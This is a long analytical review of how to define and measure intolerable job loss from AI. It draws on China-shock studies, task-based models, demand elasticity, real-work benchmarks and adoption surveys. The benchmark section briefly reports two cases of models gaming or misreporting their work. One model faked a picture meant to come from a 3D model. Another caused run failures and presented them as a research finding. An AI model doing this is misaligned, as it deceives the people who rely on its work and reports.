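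A town that depends on one industry has a similar problem even when the national economy is healthy. Other local employers who want a laid-off worker's skills are cutting jobs too, and shops and restaurants lose customers. Workers in a single occupation could face the same problem. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills the worker lacks, so the worker moves to a lower-paid occupation that still uses the old skills. If AI took over claims processing everywhere, moving to another city would not help a claims clerk.

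### What Chinese imports did to places and to people

The best-studied recent example of concentrated job loss is the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that followed the country's market reforms. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 per cent in 1991 to 17.6 per cent in 2015. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared American commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) that were more exposed to this competition with those that were less exposed, between 2000 and 2019.

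Import competition reduced the share of people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, and 86 per cent of that loss was matched by a fall in the share of people with any job. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39, and government payments replaced little of the lost income. The effects were worse where fewer people had degrees and where the local economy depended on a narrow set of industries. The effects persisted in 2019, although the surge in imports had levelled off around 2010.

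A later study, *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers as well as areas, and found that the exposed areas had more than regained the lost jobs by 2019. For every 100 working-age residents in 2000, an area one standard deviation more exposed than another lost about 1.4 more manufacturing jobs but gained 3.5 more jobs outside manufacturing. The new jobs went mostly to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job, and 62 per cent of the net gain was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. The original manufacturing workers did not, on average, recover their earnings, so a count of local jobs would miss the lasting harm to them.

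National averages hide even more. Kim, De la Barrea and Fukui (2026), in *Currency Pegs, Trade Imbalances and Unemployment*, find that the China shock made the United States better off overall. Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo (2026) find that workers outside manufacturing gained in relative earnings, partly because their employers could buy cheaper inputs, while manufacturing workers did not. The 2021 study by Autor and colleagues estimates that 33 per cent of the population lived in areas that lost on balance if the national gain was about 0.2 per cent of income, and still 6 per cent if cheaper goods made the gain as large as 1.25 per cent.

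### Who would bear the loss from AI

*AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, argues that AI is likely to do less lasting damage than Chinese imports did. The ten commuting zones most exposed to those imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, but the ten most exposed to AI have 1.2 times the average. Workers exposed to AI are also better educated and better paid. In the China shock, low-paid manufacturing workers in the hardest-hit industries lost about 1.2 years of earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

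The point about geography is convincing, but the one about education is weaker. Well-paid workers escaped the China shock by moving to firms and industries that were still growing, which would be harder if AI were affecting professional jobs everywhere. The earlier evidence is also mixed. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites research by Braga in which displaced graduates lost 20 per cent of their wages and high-school dropouts 3 per cent, but also work by Athey and colleagues that links more education to smaller losses. EIG accepts that a much faster and broader AI shock would have no precedent, though it thinks such a shock is unlikely.

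Manning and Aguirre also show why "workers exposed to AI" is too broad a group. They rated occupations by workers' savings, age, transferable skills and access to suitable jobs nearby. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. But 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative staff, are in the quarter least able to adapt. These vulnerable jobs make up an unusually large share of employment in college towns and state capitals. An average across all 37.1 million would hide the clerks' bad prospects because it would also include managers, whose prospects are good.

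New entrants are even easier to overlook. When a firm stops hiring graduates, those who never get a first job aren't counted as displaced because they had no job to lose. Yet people who start looking for work in a recession can earn less for years afterwards. Since some of the early evidence on AI concerns young workers, a definition should include a separate measure of how many people find a first job.

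Countries that export services could lose jobs without receiving the savings. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with software, its profits rise in the United States, while the Philippines loses the jobs and the income tax from them. American statistics would not include these job losses. The Philippine government would have to support the workers without being able to tax the bank's savings. A threshold that counts only workers in the developer's country would leave this harm out.

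### Five dimensions of an intolerable loss

The same kind of outcome can be tolerable or intolerable depending on its severity, which has at least five dimensions. Depth is how much each affected person loses, and breadth is how many people lose. Speed is how quickly the losses arrive compared with the time people need to find other work. Duration is how long the losses last. Reversibility is whether anyone could still repair the losses, for instance with money or retraining.

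Nearly everyone tolerates the job losses from ordinary turnover in a growing economy, but many people came to see those from the China shock as unacceptable, at least in the places it hit hardest. The verdicts below are judgements based on the studies above.

| Dimension | Ordinary US job turnover | The China shock |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Low for most people, though high for some long-serving workers | High for low-paid manufacturing workers, close to zero for the best paid |
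| Breadth | Very high: about 30 million jobs a year | Low nationally, at 1 to 2 million jobs in total, but high in some towns |
| Speed | Constant, with new jobs appearing at a similar rate | Moderate, over nearly two decades |
| Duration | Short for most people | Long: still visible in 2019 |
| Reversibility | High | Low: areas regained jobs, but the original workers mostly did not regain their earnings |

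Breadth is a misleading measure here, because the China shock would never have triggered a national limit on the number of jobs lost. Even 2 million lost jobs, spread over 16 years, come to 125,000 a year, less than half a per cent of the jobs that disappear in an ordinary year. Depth, duration and reversibility distinguish the two cases much better, so a definition should include them even if it also sets a minimum number of people affected.

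Duration and reversibility are hard to judge early on. In the first year of decline, areas hit hard by the Great Recession might have looked much like coal-mining areas, whose industry began to decline in 1980. The recession-hit areas eventually regained much of their employment, but employment in the coal-mining areas was still depressed more than 25 years after the decline began.

The China shock has a further weakness as a model of intolerable harm. An intolerable risk, in the frontier AI sense, is a reason not to go ahead. Autor and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that few economists would take their results as a case for more trade protection, and they discuss ways to help workers instead. Their evidence supports a duty to protect people from concentrated job loss better than it supports a duty to prevent its cause. An equally lasting shock that affected many more people might justify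 stopping, but no past episode settles whether it would.

### Harm before or after mitigation

A gross measure counts every displaced worker, while a net measure counts only those who are still poor once benefits and new jobs are taken into account. The threshold Raman and colleagues propose is net, because it is met only when mitigation is inadequate and people have no means to subsist.

The gross and net measures can give very different counts of the people harmed. Suppose 1,000 people who each earned $50,000 a year lose their jobs. Within two years, 600 have new jobs at their old pay and 300 have jobs at $35,000. The other 100 live on benefits of $20,000, just above the poverty line. The gross measure counts 1,000 people harmed and the net measure counts none, although 400 people are much worse off.

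The main argument against a gross measure is that most job loss does little damage. American employers lay off about 9 million people in a typical quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, of these losses cause little hardship. They see the high rate as a sign that the economy can move people and capital to more productive uses. A gross threshold could classify this turnover as a crisis. It would also leave out government support for workers, although a country with generous benefits can reasonably accept more disruption than one without them.

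A net measure has the opposite faults. It registers harm only after savings and benefits have run out, and it leaves out the worse health and lower pay of people who stay out of poverty. "After new jobs" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the displaced workers found jobs or that anyone did. Under the second meaning, the areas exposed to the China shock would have looked fully recovered.

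The best option is probably to count the displaced workers who, two years later, still earn much less than similar workers who kept their jobs. This measure falls between the other two and would count 400 people in the example. It leaves out layoffs that do little lasting damage, and new jobs reduce the count only when displaced workers get them. Earnings should be measured before benefits, so that a change in welfare policy doesn't alter the estimate of what the technology did. A second figure, after benefits, should show how well the government has responded. Statistical agencies would need to link people's earnings records over time, as Jacobson and colleagues did in Pennsylvania. The result would arrive at least two years after the layoffs, so the gross count would still be needed as an earlier warning.

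## How AI capability turns into lost jobs

A count of displaced workers who still earn much less two years later measures the end of a long process. To predict that count, a developer or a government has to connect it to something they can test beforehand, which is what a model can do. The process has several steps between capability and lost income, and it can stop at any of them. The model has to be able to do a task, firms have to find using it cheaper than paying somebody, and they have to reorganise the work around it. Demand for the workers' labour then has to fall, and the workers have to fail to find other work at similar pay. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) similarly separates exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment.

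A model may do well on a test of a task and still not be accurate enough to replace the people who do it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how much labour an AI system can replace in sorting items into categories. With 500 categories, training a small system for 10 per cent more steps increases the labour it replaces by about 5 per cent, but the increase for a medium-sized system is only about 1 per cent. Gaining the last few percentage points of accuracy can therefore cost more than it saves in wages, and a firm may do better to automate the easy cases and keep people for the rest.

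Firms also pay for more than the software itself. Somebody has to connect it to the firm's records, check its output and answer for its mistakes. Sometimes the law prevents firms from replacing workers entirely. Court reporters are among the occupations most exposed to AI, but in most jurisdictions a person must still certify the transcript, according to *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report (Richmond, 2026).

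Many firms buy AI without reorganising anything. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and mostly meant paying for subscriptions. On balance, the executives expected small job losses in the near term, and larger companies expected bigger cuts in routine clerical jobs.

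Whether reorganising is profitable depends partly on how many tasks a job contains. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the aleximas newsletter, gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If that task is the whole job, the firm saves all the wages it pays for the job. If the workers have 19 other tasks, the firm saves only a little of their time. The post argues that lorry drivers are therefore at greater risk than management consultants, although standard exposure scores rank the consultants higher.

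### The task-based model

Economists often study demand for labour by modelling production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the resulting loss of work the displacement effect. Two other effects can offset it. Under the productivity effect, automation lowers costs, so customers buy more, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. Under the reinstatement effect, new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

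Suppose an insurer's clerks work 1,000 hours a week on claims and software takes over 400 of them. Cheaper policies then attract 15 per cent more customers, which raises the remaining 600 hours to 690. If the insurer also needs 100 hours a week for a new task, investigating complaints about the software's decisions, the total is 790 hours. The clerks have lost 21 per cent of their work, about half of the 40 per cent they would have lost from the displacement effect alone.

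A mediocre technology can be worse for workers than an excellent one. If the software costs almost as much as the clerks did, the insurer still cuts 400 hours, but it saves too little to lower its prices much, so it attracts few new customers.

New tasks seem to matter at least as much as lost ones. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, between 1980 and 2016. When automation took over 10 per cent of a group's tasks, the group's wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and hours worked per person fell by 8.2 per cent. An extra 10 per cent of new tasks raised relative wages by 8.5 per cent and hours by 26 per cent. These comparisons can't show what automation did to wages overall, because they leave out any gain that all the groups shared.

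New tasks may not arrive in time, or may not suit the people who lost the old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before their study partly to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement. In the simulations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks balance automation, and at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear.

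Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effect of AI on both depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between workers and AI as their relative cost changes. More AI reduces the labour share if this elasticity is above 1, but reduces wages only if it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, also conclude that automation can raise wages while the labour share falls, up to a point that depends on the amount of capital per worker.

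### Why the same saving can cut jobs or create them

The productivity effect depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. If e is 2, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 2 per cent.

Suppose AI takes over 30 per cent of the labour in a job at no cost, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If wages are the only cost, the price falls to 0.7 of its old level, and sales rise to 0.7 to the power −e. Each sale now needs 0.7 times as much labour, so employment becomes

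0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1 − e).

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) assumes competitive markets, where prices fall in step with labour costs. In its model, higher productivity adds jobs in an industry only if e, the price elasticity of demand, is above 1. Elasticity here is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. By this reasoning, if productivity rises by 43 per cent, employment falls by 16 per cent when e is 0.5, stays level when e is 1, and rises by 43 per cent when e is 2.

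The results are much worse for workers if AI costs money or firms keep part of the saving as profit.

| e | Free AI, full saving passed on | AI costs a third of the wages it saves | Free AI, half the saving kept as profit | Free AI, full saving kept as profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −22% | −24% | −30% |
| 1 | 0% | −13% | −18% | −30% |
| 2 | +43% | +9% | −3% | −30% |

The column in which firms keep half the saving as profit also applies to a competitive industry where wages are half of costs, because a 30 per cent cut in labour there lowers the price by 15 per cent. In both cases, employment falls unless e is at least about 2.2.

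The example also assumes that wages, quality and customers' incomes stay the same, and that e does not change as the price drops. It covers one occupation, so it leaves out any jobs created elsewhere when customers or shareholders spend their gains. A 30 per cent labour saving is also quite large. It means each worker produces 43 per cent more, whereas Bengio and colleagues report gains of 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces, equivalent to labour savings of 13 to 23 per cent.

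The assumption that e stays constant is the most doubtful of these over a long period. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. Bessen explains that early price cuts let people buy cloth for uses they could not previously afford. Once they had most of the cloth they wanted, further cuts added little to sales. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers in one large branch of the textile industry fell from over 300,000 to 16,000. Trade was partly responsible, but Bessen thinks the main causes were technology and changing demand. AI could likewise cause an occupation to grow for some years before it shrinks.

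Good estimates of e for office work are scarce. Richmond used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to estimate how much more of each occupation's output people would buy if the price fell by 10 per cent. In these estimates, demand for software developers and graphic designers was among the most responsive, while demand for firefighters hardly changed. Combining the estimates with exposure and the need for a human worker, Richmond puts 18 per cent of American jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term and expects 12 per cent to grow. Another 24 per cent would still need people, though perhaps fewer of them, and the rest would change less. Richmond calls the elasticities rough indicators, and they were generated by a language model and published by a company that sells the technology. They are useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but too weak to support a numerical threshold.

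### When AI can do almost everything

If AI takes over most of a job, the remaining tasks can become more valuable. Suppose a job has four tasks, and the value of the result is the product of their qualities, so failing at one ruins the whole. A worker who divides her time equally does each task at a quality of 1. If AI takes over one task, she has a third more time for each of the others. If their quality rises in proportion, the value of the result is (4/3)³, or about 2.37, times the quality of the AI's work. The result is better than before as long as the AI's quality is above 0.42, so she is more productive even if the AI does its task only half as well as she did.

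This is a simple case of the model in Gans and Goldfarb (2026), *O-Ring Automation*. They conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. But this protection can end abruptly, because the firm no longer needs her once AI can do the fourth task as well. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when AI improves smoothly.

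Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Demand for human work rises while people still do some essential steps, and falls once machines can do them all. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the steps that hold back output "weak links" and think they could last for decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Their forecasts are about output, but they imply that people who can do the remaining tasks would stay scarce for a long time. One weakness is that they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a method they call heroic.

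*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens when no tasks are left that only people can do. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. In the model, which the paper uses to simulate four scenarios, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down, while investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

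| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then start growing again after about nine years |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
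| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about three years |

With their starting values, wages in both AGI scenarios end up about 64 per cent below where they began. If some tasks always remain unautomated, wages can keep growing, but only if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. With the same values, that means automating no more than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

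Wages may give officials little warning of a collapse, because they can be at a record high just before it. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labour, and tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks. Once machines do about 83 per cent of tasks, wages fall by roughly 85 per cent.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, even though AI in his model can eventually do all work. Computing power stays scarce, so a worker who saves some of it still has value, and her wage settles at or below the cost of the computing needed to replace her. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing expands, but total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before,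 so the wider economy must pay them at least as much.

That argument holds only if people need no scarce resources besides their own skills and computing power. Restrepo accepts that it fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for other resources, though he expects AGI to also expand the supply of land and energy. His workers start without any computing power, whereas workers in Korinek and Suh's model start with machines. In that model, the cost of renting a machine roughly triples once machines can do any task, so workers who tried to carry on as before could no longer afford their equipment. This difference probably explains much of why wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but not in Restrepo's.

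Even if Restrepo is right about the total, some workers can lose heavily. Wages change gradually when a shortage of computing power holds automation back, but if computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better algorithms, pay in an occupation can drop suddenly once AI can do the last of its tasks.

The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the wider dispute about AI and growth largely to bottlenecks. Wages depend mainly on whether people will keep some tasks that the economy can't do without, and for how long. People could keep these tasks because AI can't do them, or because society chooses to reserve them for people, as it might with the work of judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that enough reserved jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. Wages also depend on the speed of investment and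 on natural resources. When they add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

### Harm without layoffs

A firm can cut its workforce without dismissing anybody by not replacing staff who leave. The people harmed are those it would otherwise have hired. In the worked example, the number of jobs falls by 16 per cent when e is 0.5. A firm that loses 15 per cent of its staff each year and replaces none of them would reach that level in about 13 months.

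In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) separates layoffs from reduced hiring in a simulation of 300 people and 25 firms, where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI costs 70 per cent of a human wage, 12.2 fewer people have work on average, 7.2 because of layoffs and 5.0 because of reduced hiring. When AI costs as much as a person, firms lay off nobody, but 27.7 fewer people have work and unemployment rises by 9.2 percentage points. This is because AI still fills many vacancies, and firms expand less when it saves them no money.

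The second result depends on the strange assumptions that AI applicants are practically unlimited in number and find every vacancy at once, and that wages never adjust. A real firm would have little reason to buy software that costs as much as an employee and does the job no better. Fofanah says the figures do not describe real markets. But the simulation does show why laws against dismissal offer incomplete protection. In it, five people lose their jobs to AI priced at 70 per cent of the wage even when firing is too expensive to be worthwhile.

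Reduced hiring may also lead to a shortage of skilled workers later. Junior lawyers learn judgement partly by reviewing routine contracts, so a firm that gives those contracts to AI saves on wages but loses that training. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes an implicit bargain in which novices accept lower pay to work beside an expert and learn what nobody can fully write down. That bargain may end if AI lets experts work without novices.

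*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models the supply of new senior workers as the product of three quantities, each measured relative to its level before AI: the number of juniors, the share of their work they do without AI, and the share of tasks that AI can't yet do reliably. Suppose a firm employs 20 per cent fewer juniors, they hand half their work to AI, and AI goes from handling none of the tasks reliably to handling 40 per cent. The supply of new seniors falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24 per cent of its former level. The firm might not notice the shortage for years, until its current seniors retire.

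Firms could prevent this by giving juniors some of the hard work to do unaided, or by redesigning entry-level jobs. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that call-centre recruits could learn by supervising and correcting AI, but leaves open whether firms will pay for this. Each firm has a reason not to, since rivals can hire away the people it trains. The shortage would matter less if AI learned to do senior work too, but then senior jobs would also be at risk.

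### One capability, two outcomes

The country imagined earlier has 300,000 call-centre workers and a model that can handle nine in ten of their customers' questions. How many of those workers lose their jobs depends heavily on the later steps. Both columns below describe the same model, use invented figures, and assume that firms cut jobs only through layoffs.

| Step | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
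| Workers whose employers find AI cheaper | 60%: 180,000 | 90%: 270,000 |
| Of these, workers whose employers reorganise within two years | 50%: 90,000 | 90%: 243,000 |
| Fall in labour needed per call | 40% | 70% |
| Rise in the number of calls | 10% | 10% |
| Jobs lost | 30,600 | about 162,800 |
| Displaced workers still earning much less two years later | One third: 10,200 | Two thirds: about 108,500 |

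The model's capability is the same in both cases, but the harm is more than ten times as large in the fast one. If a definition set the limit at 50,000 workers with lasting harm, the model would be intolerable only in the fast case.

A capability test is still useful for ruling out harm, because a model that can't do the work can't replace the people who do it. Governments can also use one to decide when to start collecting data on prices, adoption and hiring. But a capability threshold alone can't limit the number of people harmed. A definition meant to limit that number has to state the harm directly and require assessors to publish their assumption for each step. If two assessors reached different totals, they could then see whether they disagree about how fast firms will reorganise, how customers will respond or how many workers will recover, and look for evidence on that point.

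## Measuring what AI can do at work and how much it is used

Earnings records show lasting harm only two years or more after a layoff, which is too late to prevent it. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the harm occurs. For jobs, today's leading indicators measure either what AI can do or how widely people and firms use it.

### Exposure scores

To calculate an exposure score, raters take a list of the tasks in an occupation and judge whether AI could do each one or speed it up. The score is the share of tasks they judge that AI could do or speed up. If a payroll clerk has 20 listed tasks and the raters pick out 12, the occupation is 60 per cent exposed. If those 12 tasks take up only a third of a clerk's week, a score weighted by hours would be about 33 per cent.

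The raters are often AI models. *AI & Jobs*, a review by the US advocacy group TechEquity of 28 widely cited studies, counts 13 that find or predict significant job displacement. More than half of those 13 used an AI model to decide which tasks AI could do, sometimes the same model whose abilities were being assessed. TechEquity also objects that exposure studies treat a job as a set of separate tasks and assume that employers will replace anyone whose tasks AI can do. The group wants to counter the idea that mass job loss is inevitable, but its criticisms are reasonable, though the last applies more to how people interpret the scores than to the scores themselves.

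An exposure score doesn't show whether AI will increase or reduce employment, and high exposure has gone with both job growth and job decline. Younger and older workers in the same occupation share a score, although they have fared differently in the research that Bengio and colleagues reviewed. The score also leaves out how customers respond to lower prices, which can decide whether the same labour saving cuts jobs or creates them. Exposure scores can help a government choose which occupations to watch, but a rise in the score for payroll clerks from 60 to 70 per cent wouldn't show whether their jobs were at risk.

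### Tests on real work

A more direct method is to give AI jobs that people have already done for pay. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $632.60. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best AI agent's rate was 2.5 per cent, or six projects.

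Less than a year later, the best rate was 15.8 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center, a nonprofit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, had also improved the set-up, so part of the gain came from better tools. Agents could now use more than 30 professional applications and work on a project for up to 24 hours, while a second AI agent criticised their drafts. Anthropic announced an improved version of Fable in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), so the best rate may now be higher.

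The choice of judge can change a score more than a new model does. The Center's automated judge, which was tuned on older models, passed 17.9 per cent of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from a 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model, which was crude. The automated judge ranked the models roughly correctly, so it could track progress, but a threshold set at a fixed percentage needs human judges.

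OpenAI's GDPval test gave very different results in the same month that the Remote Labor Index came out. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. The quality of the best models' work was already approaching that of the experts. The highest score on the 220 public tasks is now 79.9 per cent, according to Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard.

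The Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* explains that the two tests disagree mainly because their tasks differ in content and context. GDPval leans towards the writing, research and administrative work that many professions share. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video, audio and architecture, and requires an agent to finish the whole project. A threshold of "50 per cent on a test of real work" could therefore take effect years earlier or later, depending on which test a regulator chose.

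Scores also vary between fields. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the top score on both a set of legal tasks (27.4 per cent) and a set of accounting tasks (71.5 per cent). The two sets come from different partners, so stricter marking of the legal tasks may partly explain the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to test each occupation separately.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the information and access a new employee would get, including a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

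The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard. Epoch did drop basic chart-making from the test, though, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

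### What the tests leave out

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise along with AI's usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do all the work of a profession. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to a client, physical work, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Even its longest projects, at over 100 hours, are short compared with running a company's accounts for a year. An AI agent in a test also doesn't have to coordinate with colleagues or answer for a mistake that surfaces later.

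Some tests come closer to office life. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* puts an agent in a small simulated company, with an inbox, spreadsheets and customer records, and scores only the data the agent leaves behind. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 43 per cent on human resources tasks. The simulation doesn't include colleagues who change their minds or take legal action.

The tests can also understate the threat to jobs. An evaluator judges whether the AI's work is as good as the professional's, but a café owner may accept a worse logo that costs almost nothing. Work that fails the test can also save labour. If a designer can fix a rejected draft in three hours instead of spending ten on a new one, the firm needs fewer designers.

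The length of task a model can complete is not a suitable threshold for this kind of work, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That holds fairly well in programming, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

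### Why adoption rates differ

In one survey examined in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In another, about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of firms and the second is a share of people.

A hypothetical economy has 90 firms of 10 workers each and 10 firms of 100 workers each. Managers at 13 of the small firms and five of the large ones say that their firm uses AI, so the adoption rate is 18 per cent of firms. Those firms employ 630 of the 1,900 workers, so the rate is 33 per cent when weighted by employment. If 60 per cent of their staff use AI, and 30 per cent of workers at the other firms use a chatbot without their managers' knowledge, then 759 people, or 40 per cent of all workers, use AI. The real figures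 follow a similar pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment.

Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write job adverts could have gone from "no" to "yes" without changing how it used AI. A threshold based on the yearly rise in adoption would need to exclude increases caused by such changes in wording.

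The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of firms used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and that 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it six months later. Such expectations have become a good forecast of adoption. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' expectations with their later use of AI. In late 2023, adoption grew only about half as fast as firms had expected. But in the last quarter of 2025, over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

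These surveys count a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. Polling by Epoch AI suggests the first kind of firm is more typical, since people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task. Epoch thinks a change in that pattern would point to greater disruption, so such a change is a better early warning than the adoption rate.

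### Telling automation from assistance

Developers can see how people use their models. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, separates automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user learns, gets feedback or works on the task with Claude. Anthropic has Claude answer a standard set of questions about each sampled conversation, including how much autonomy the AI had.

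In September 2025, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface, which lets a company's software send requests without anybody typing them, compared with about 50 per cent of use on the Claude.ai website. Anthropic (2026) sampled one week in February for its March 2026 report. Augmentation accounted for 53 per cent of conversations on the website, up from 52 per cent in November, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automation through the programming interface fell sharply over the same period, but PPC Land attributes this to a shift in how workflows were classified, so the fall is weak evidence that firms were involving people more. The latest edition, from June, adds a label for what each conversation produced and a survey, launched in April, of how users think AI is changing their work (Anthropic, 2026).

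Neither the automation label nor the augmentation label measures what happened to anyone's job. If an accountant tells Claude to reconcile a ledger and then spends the afternoon with clients, her use counts as automation, although she is still employed. It counts as augmentation when a manager dismisses two analysts and works through their reports with Claude, correcting it as he goes. To connect usage with displacement, researchers would have to link the conversations to employers' payrolls, and privacy makes that difficult.

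### When a model passes 40 per cent of projects

Suppose a model passes 40 per cent of projects in some field, and a freelancer charges $200 for each. A firm could try the AI first, check the result, and pay the freelancer whenever the AI fails. This saves money only if the cost per success (the cost of an attempt plus a check, divided by the pass rate) is below $200. The figures below are invented.

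| What the firm does | Average cost per project |
|---|---|
| Pays a freelancer for everything | $200 |
| Tries AI first, at $60 an attempt and $40 a check | $220 |
| Tries AI first, at $15 an attempt and $40 a check | $175 |
| The same, but the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $1,000 | $223 |
| Pays $15 and $40, but knows beforehand which projects the AI will pass | $142 |

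The pass rate is 40 per cent in every row with AI, yet the firm may save more than a quarter of its costs or lose money. The firm saves more when attempts are cheap, but expensive mistakes can wipe out the savings. If it knows in advance where the AI will succeed, it saves a further $33 a project because it stops paying for attempts that fail.

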